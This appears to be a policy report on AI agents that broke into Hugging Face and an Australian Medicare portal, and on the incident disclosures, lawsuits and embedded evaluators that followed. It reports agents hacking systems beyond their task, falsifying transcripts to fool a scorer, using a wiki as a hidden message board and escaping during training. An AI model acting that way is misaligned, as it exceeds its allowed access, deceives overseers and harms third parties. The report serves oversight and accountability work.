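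The evidence about motive comes from labels that AI assistants gave to 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The assistants judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. They classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely, so OpenAI's first account looks incomplete rather than plainly wrong.

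Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but ethical doubts very rarely stopped the others. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, though more skilful ones could have escaped notice. The agents' stated aim in those found was always to fool the scorer, not people.

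### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI decided which dates the researchers would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier message boards and their later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, response and repair plans. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and the outside report to 91. Only OpenAI's report covers the warnings that the company missed, and the outside researchers did not see it before publication.

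Just before the agreement, METR published a description of what such an investigation should cover. Six of the seven agreed questions resembled METR's. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a useful question, though the answer could shift some of the blame to the test's designers. The agreement left three of METR's topics for later: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

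OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' private report included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. It also removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model. In return, the researchers could say whether they thought important information was missing. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

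Critics say such a report should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the investigators, limited their questions and edited the result, and it can decline to invite them next time. Mother Jones makes a similar objection to the longer access agreements that OpenAI has since signed with METR and three other evaluators, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much.

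Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that they knew a report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's emphasis and tone. They stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

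The critics' objection holds for the investigation as a whole but is weaker against its findings. The researchers contradicted OpenAI's account of the motive, tested whether its data were complete and published a long list of their own possible errors. A company trying to control every conclusion would be unlikely to allow that. But no independent investigator examined why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, which is probably the most important question for deciding who was at fault.

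Air accident investigation is a better model. In the United States, aircraft manufacturers contribute expertise to investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board, but the board sets the scope, can demand evidence and publishes its own conclusions. An AI company could cooperate in the same way without controlling the report.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face discovered its breach itself, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, did not discover its own. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government considered the damage minor.

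Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training. On 10 September, at 2.42 a.m. Australian time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until 19 September.

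Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the use of a public mailbox unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the news took another nine days to get from Services Australia's inbox to his office.

The choice of inbox may explain some of those nine days. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", much as an outside researcher would, and the agency began by checking whether the vulnerability was real. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had already used it. A break-in requires an immediate search of the logs, whereas an unexploited weakness can often wait for a daily check of the inbox. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works well for reporting weaknesses, and OpenAI knows how to use it. On 6 July, the day after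 it found that agents had taken over its internal software service, it reported the weakness to the software's maker. There was no equally familiar way to tell an organisation that an AI company's agent had been inside its systems.

Other victims may also learn of an incident late, or from the press. OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after a news report, and said that more transparency was needed.

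Anthropic has had this problem too, not just OpenAI. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The public learned of the earliest of those tests at least three months after it took place.

### How the delays compare with legal deadlines

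OpenAI notified Services Australia at least 29 days after recording the incident. Several existing rules require a first report much sooner.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours after learning of the breach |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Operators of important services | National cybersecurity authority | 24 hours for an early warning |
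| Australian critical infrastructure law | Operators of critical infrastructure | Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 12 hours if the impact is significant, otherwise 72 |
| Australian Privacy Act | The organisation holding the personal data | Privacy regulator and affected people | 30 days to assess a suspected breach, then as soon as practicable |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models that signed it | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

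The first four rules mainly bind the organisation whose data or systems were breached. They assume that the victim finds out first and that the intruder is a criminal who won't report anything. In the Medicare case, the intruder's operator knew about the breach for weeks while the victim did not. The EU Code binds AI companies but doesn't require them to tell victims. The closest existing duty may be in European data protection law, which requires contractors to tell their clients about a breach without undue delay. OpenAI was not working for Services Australia, so even a similar Australian rule would not have covered it.

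A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by 26 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI apparently had not noticed the breach. A deadline therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents, because otherwise companies could have less to report simply by monitoring less.

A company can notify victims before it has all the facts, because a first notice can be short and identify what is still uncertain, as the EU's early warnings do. The notice should go to the victim's security staff and the national cyber agency at the same time, so that one unread message cannot delay the response. The usual argument for waiting is that early reports may be wrong. A warning about every suspicious run would also overwhelm the recipients, since OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs. But OpenAI's chief strategy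 officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had waited to learn more of the facts and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

Telling the victim is also different from telling the public. By mid-September OpenAI had promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready, and Services Australia's security chief wanted an agreement that neither side would publish alone. A short delay can give the victim time to fix a weakness. But a victim may also want a delay to avoid embarrassment, so it should not be able to postpone publication indefinitely.

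### The Australian inquiries

Australia set up a taskforce to review how government handles AI-related cyber incidents and whether OpenAI's agent had broken the law. It began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

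In September, the deputy prime minister said that the agent's contact with three other government websites looked normal and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But by the time of Kwon's hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites.

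Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on AI models to search its records for other incidents, more than the total value of the free model access the METR and Redwood researchers had used. An Anthropic representative told the same hearing that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

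### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that the testing is a public nuisance because it endangers a considerable number of people.

OpenAI has itself published some of the facts behind the suit, so they are hardly in dispute. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its staff had resumed testing after seeing earlier signs of trouble. The legal conclusions are still allegations, as is Bonta's claim, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the attack was the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety.

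According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. The larger figure counts every reported loss of control during testing, not just successful attacks. OpenAI may still have been investigating the unpublished incidents, so the gap doesn't prove that it meant to hide them.

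The complaint also describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but the state's other demands probably matter more to OpenAI. California wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

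OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It cites the technical and independent reports it has helped publish as evidence of its openness, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The terms of the report by Wijk and colleagues excluded the safeguards that California calls inadequate, so the report only weakly supports OpenAI's defence. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over records about those safeguards and the decision to resume testing.

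## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to ask the company for the records they read. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more lasting arrangement, in which both companies would take in embedded evaluators. These are third-party assessors who work inside an AI company for a period with access to its internal systems. By late November each company had several such arrangements under way, but only one of them came close to what the two heads had promised.

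### What the companies promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly. Most of his plan depended on other companies or on governments, but Anthropic could embed evaluators on its own. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he gave METR as an example and said that such a team would have a desk, a badge, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team could approach employees directly. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the team's reports, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the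 company*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* calls his response brief, so most of the detail comes from Amodei. But Altman did say that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report by the American public broadcaster NPR carried by WXPR. Amodei (2026) uses the same phrase for his own pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

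Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) paraphrases this clause as a pledge by companies to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The Accord does not specify how the evaluators should work, and it has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

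A company could keep the Accord's promise by commissioning the kind of outside test that OpenAI has used since GPT-4. Giving evaluators employee-like access is far more demanding. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that when OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it described them as supporting its commitments under the Accord and left out Altman's earlier promise. OpenAI has probably done what it promised under the Accord.

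### Two three-week trials

METR had already tried this kind of work at both companies. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal agents and, according to METR's *Updates*, discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results in March 2026.

The trial at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, starting on the day the company admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. The broadcaster CNA reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the computers the researchers used never left the building. They too found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had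 not verified the repairs.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not disclose on their own whether it had done so. METR had better terms on this point in its May joint report on four companies.

The trials are good evidence that embedding evaluators works, because one or two people found weaknesses within weeks that the companies' own staff had missed. But the exercise at OpenAI ended too early for METR and Redwood to test the company's repairs. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards again after each repair. A return visit of a few days would have let METR and Redwood do the same, and readers would not have to rely on OpenAI's own account of its repairs.

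### Anthropic hires a consulting company

On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty is to test models, try to make them misbehave, and check both their safeguards and whether they act as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. They had not yet decided what Faculty would see or how it would report.

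Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It justified this by citing the urgency of the task and said that in the long run money "should come from pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a similar common fund in 2025, but their fund would also have chosen the assessor.

The fee is probably a smaller conflict of interest than the rest of Accenture's business. Anthropic's criteria, published in October, require that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that one client's fee would hardly make it dependent. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A harsh report from Faculty could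 hurt a product its parent company is helping to sell.

On the same day, more than 100 researchers published an open letter about this kind of tie. The signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wanted embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, an evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, "should not have other significant ...", and should not take any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

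Accenture appears to fail the test on commercial business. It can pass the one on payment, because the letter forbids only fees that depend on the result. METR follows a stricter rule and takes no money for risk assessments. The letter's weaker rule is sensible if the aim is to have more than a handful of evaluators, because few organisations can raise enough from donors to work without fees.

By October more than 200 researchers had signed the letter, which also asks for broad access, evaluators' control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a more formal standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Neither document binds an AI company that has not agreed to it.

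METR added its own proposals on 14 October. It wants developers to permit private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it said evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". By this standard, "employee-like" access for an evaluator who studies deception would match that of the company's own deception researchers, but would not extend to unrelated records such as payroll.

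### The October dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". In October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had been negotiating for significant control over what evaluators could publish. The article, carried by The Indian Express, cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

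Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The trial that summer had not met that standard. METR and Redwood published its results two weeks later under terms that did not let them disclose redactions on their own.

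The companies' main fear is that an evaluator working inside one company will carry its secrets to another. One of Reuters' sources said that employees could watch the evaluators at work, and that evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at a competitor at the same time.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, because METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a single remark about a training method could greatly help a competitor. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

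The ban on simultaneous work does less damage than requiring an observer from the company. The ban ties up scarce evaluators but doesn't interfere with their work. An observer would also protect secrets, but would make private interviews impossible, and few employees will criticise their employer's safety work in front of a colleague who may report back.

No precaution fully solves the problem, because some secrets are also evidence about risk. For example, the amount of computing power in a company's next training run would help an evaluator judge whether its models are about to improve faster, but competitors could also use it to work out how much they need to spend. If the company removes the figure, it protects a legitimate secret but weakens the published argument.

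Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR had admitted to the same pressure after its joint report in May, and a formal right to publish doesn't remove that pressure.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working at the company. They have office space, Anthropic computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

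Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits to the evaluators. The first two have little bearing on most of METR's questions, but architecture matters more because it affects how well anyone can monitor a model's reasoning. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, and it generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review if they are important enough. The team is also separate from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

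Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as excessive as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. These terms are very close to what Amodei promised in September. They are much better than the terms of METR's review of another part of Anthropic's work that month, which Anthropic could have vetoed entirely.

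Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named in October |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

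SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. It was also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

A trial period for new evaluators is understandable, because an inexperienced one may misread what it sees or disclose something dangerous. But the approval rule in the first tier contradicts Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". It also gives a new evaluator a reason to go easy on the company, which reads the evaluator's first report and decides whether to promote the evaluator. Anthropic could reduce this problem by setting the conditions for promotion in advance and not basing them on the content of the findings.

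### What a redacted report looks like

METR published a long report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the report's redactions, said the work began before the September pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat. The report is still the best available example of what outsiders can learn with deep access, and of how much the public may never see.

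METR studied how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the improvement is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work came to roughly 140 person-days, nearly eight times as much as the three researchers had for the Hugging Face investigation.

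METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of a public index that combines scores from many tests. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

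Readers can do little to narrow these ranges themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The table is better than an undisclosed redaction, because readers who know that METR relied on a certain kind of data, and that Anthropic removed it, can judge how much they have to take on trust. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Outside experts, who can't see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

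Under that agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR's six embedded employees have better terms, because Anthropic can redact only information in agreed categories. The benefit will depend on how broad those categories are. If one category covers everything that could help a competitor progress faster, the embedded team's reports on the same subject will have the same gaps.

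### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it. They cover Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
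|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question studied | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What do models' internals reveal during training, and how can OpenAI correct bad behaviour? |
| Duration | Four months | Not public | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Not public |
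| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documentation | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail |
| Contact with staff | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo may ask for others | No terms public | Researchers OpenAI has approved | No terms public, though OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |
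| Right to publish | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Findings, except results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Findings as the work progresses, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

OpenAI chose all four assessors. It supplies tools and computing power for at least some of the work, but there appears to be no public information on whether it also pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. None of the terms reported so far require OpenAI to act on the assessors' findings.

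Apollo has the most ambitious task. Its team of six will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models did not attempt it while OpenAI used them internally, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if a model can hide its reasoning, the monitors may have missed its attempts. Apollo will therefore have to establish how good the monitors are before it can rely much on a record that shows no attempts.

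METR will examine one very large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

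Transluce will check OpenAI's tests instead of running a separate set. This could be an efficient use of six weeks, because a fault in a standard test affects every model that OpenAI has judged by it. The planned second stage would also include information on how test results affect release decisions. That is arguably the most important part of the programme for the public, but it is so far only a shared intention.

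Goodfire differs from the other evaluators because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and he seems right. The work may be valuable, but a firm that helps to correct a model's training is poorly placed to judge the result, much as Arthur Andersen was when it both consulted for Enron and audited it. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, although it may become a takeover target again.

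### How talking to employees works

Apollo's rules on conversations with OpenAI employees are unusually detailed. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If someone who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish information from a discussion with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

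Suppose an engineer on the approved list mentions that a monitoring tool was switched off for two weeks during a training run. Apollo could check the monitoring records for the gap and publish it if it is there. If the agreed access doesn't cover those records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. OpenAI can refuse, and readers would then learn only that it declined to confirm something. An engineer who is not on the list faces an earlier obstacle, because OpenAI would hear about the conversation before it happened.

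The rule on confirmation has a good purpose. Employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a careful auditor would look for a second source anyway. The rule on approaching assessors is harder to justify, because the people OpenAI did not think to include may be the ones who know about the problems it overlooked. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

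### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Before announcing the programme, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the outside report on Hugging Face. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. Mowshowitz summarises the stated reason as inappropriate sharing of information during a safety collaboration with outsiders.

The three researchers say they are worried that OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. Altman had already publicly promised continued, employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk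 back".

Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI describes what the researchers did and the researchers describe the policy they were working under. Outsiders can't judge whether the sharing was improper without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom. The researchers have an obvious reason to think badly of OpenAI, but their description of the access terms matches the terms Apollo has published.

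Whoever is right, the dismissals may make embedded evaluation harder. An employee with doubts about a safety test now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders, and that Apollo would have to tell the company about an unplanned conversation. OpenAI could reassure its staff by publishing a short list of what they may always tell an assessor, such as a known fault in a safeguard. The open letter's demand for protection from retaliation would do more good if it clearly covered employees as well as evaluators.

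### Is this employee-like access?

Most critics of OpenAI's programme think it is worthwhile but not what Altman promised. Von Arx objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and that it dictated different terms to each assessor.

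Mowshowitz raises perhaps the most serious objection, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments. The terms of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack had left much the same gap.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI described these agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow.

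No binding or generally accepted standard exists, and Anthropic said much the same in September, but that doesn't explain the gap between the promise and the agreements. Altman's phrase sets a standard OpenAI can apply, because the company knows what its employees can see. By November, METR's October proposals and the outline of Anthropic's agreement with METR were also public, so OpenAI had at least one working example to copy.

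No employee sees everything, which would be a better defence of limiting assessors' access. Large companies restrict their most valuable secrets to a few teams, and Anthropic withholds its architecture from METR. But an employee assigned to a training run, unlike an assessor studying it, can read the team's messages and ask a colleague what went wrong, which is how people learn what the official records leave out.

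The policy advocate Nathan Calvin considers METR's scope extremely narrow but calls the agreements reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones, which seems fair. OpenAI has come closer to keeping its promise on publication than on access, at least with Apollo, since it can't remove an Apollo finding simply because it looks bad. The access terms are those a contractor would get for a well-defined job, and OpenAI should describe them that way.

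### People and money

Embedding occupies a large share of the few people who do this work. If the staff numbers that Brundage and colleagues estimated in January still hold, the six people Apollo has at OpenAI are about a third of its staff, and the six METR has at Anthropic are between an eighth and nearly a third of its staff. Because of confidentiality, METR's six cannot discuss their findings with the rest of METR.

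Embedded evaluators are shorter of people than of money. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, which it plans to spend on work including risk assessments and incident investigations. Anthropic's share of the Accenture partnership alone is at least $200 million a year. If both sums are spent as planned, the best-funded embedded evaluator will be the one paid by the company it evaluates.

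Evaluators funded by donations also face questions about their independence. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses the concern about direct payment but only partly the concern about personal ties, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. The practical answer is to have several evaluators with different funders examine the same company. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point when he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

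No report from any of the new embedded teams seems to have appeared by late November. METR had added nothing to its list of updates after 5 November. If Transluce and Apollo started work when OpenAI announced the agreements, Transluce will finish its first six weeks at the end of December, and Apollo will finish its four months in mid-March 2027. Amodei has already proposed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for a law on frontier AI, in his November essay.

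## American bills and laws on independent verification

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own embedded evaluators and negotiated the terms, and the White House Accord has no legal force. American legislators have been working on a firmer system in which the government licenses private bodies to check AI companies. California adopted a voluntary version in September 2026. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors, and a bill in Congress would do both.

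### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call the idea "regulatory markets". The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. Britain's roadworthiness test for cars is partly similar, because the state licenses private garages to inspect cars and drivers choose a garage. But the state also tells the garages what to test, whereas private regulators of AI would compete by developing their own methods.

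Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a version of this for AI and calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom (2026) argues that legislators should set a goal, let verifiers improve their methods, and revoke the licence of any verifier that does poor work. It advises against writing particular tests into a statute because AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with".

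### The first version of California's SB 813

Fathom sponsored SB 813, a bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. Its early text called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs. Certification was voluntary, but McNerney's office promised "certain legal protections" to developers who obtained it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes how a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) would have worked. An applicant would send California's attorney general a plan for auditing AI models and applications before and after release. The plan had to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and models that act on their own or escape. It also had to explain how developers would report incidents, how the MRO would protect whistleblowers and when a changed model would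 need a new certificate. The attorney general could not modify the plan. Once designated, an MRO could certify models for three years before having to reapply, and would withdraw certificates from models that fell short.

Despite the name, the bill reserved no seats on an MRO for any group of stakeholders. The attorney general would consider the staff's qualifications and the MRO's independence from the AI industry, but the bill set no threshold for independence. Each MRO would audit its own board, its funding and civil society's role in its work, then report the results to the attorney general. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill excluded industry from MROs. The bill illustrates one speaker's objection that any organisation can call itself multi-stakeholder, because the text did not make clear who would make the decisions.

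The bill later gained a body with fixed seats, after it had dropped the word "multistakeholder". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a seven-member state commission that would write the standards for private auditors to apply. Amendments that July assigned the seats to a large AI business, a small one, an accountant, an academic, representatives of civil society and of workers, and the attorney general. The Chamber objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The commission had been removed from the bill by the time the governor signed it.

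### How the legal protection shrank

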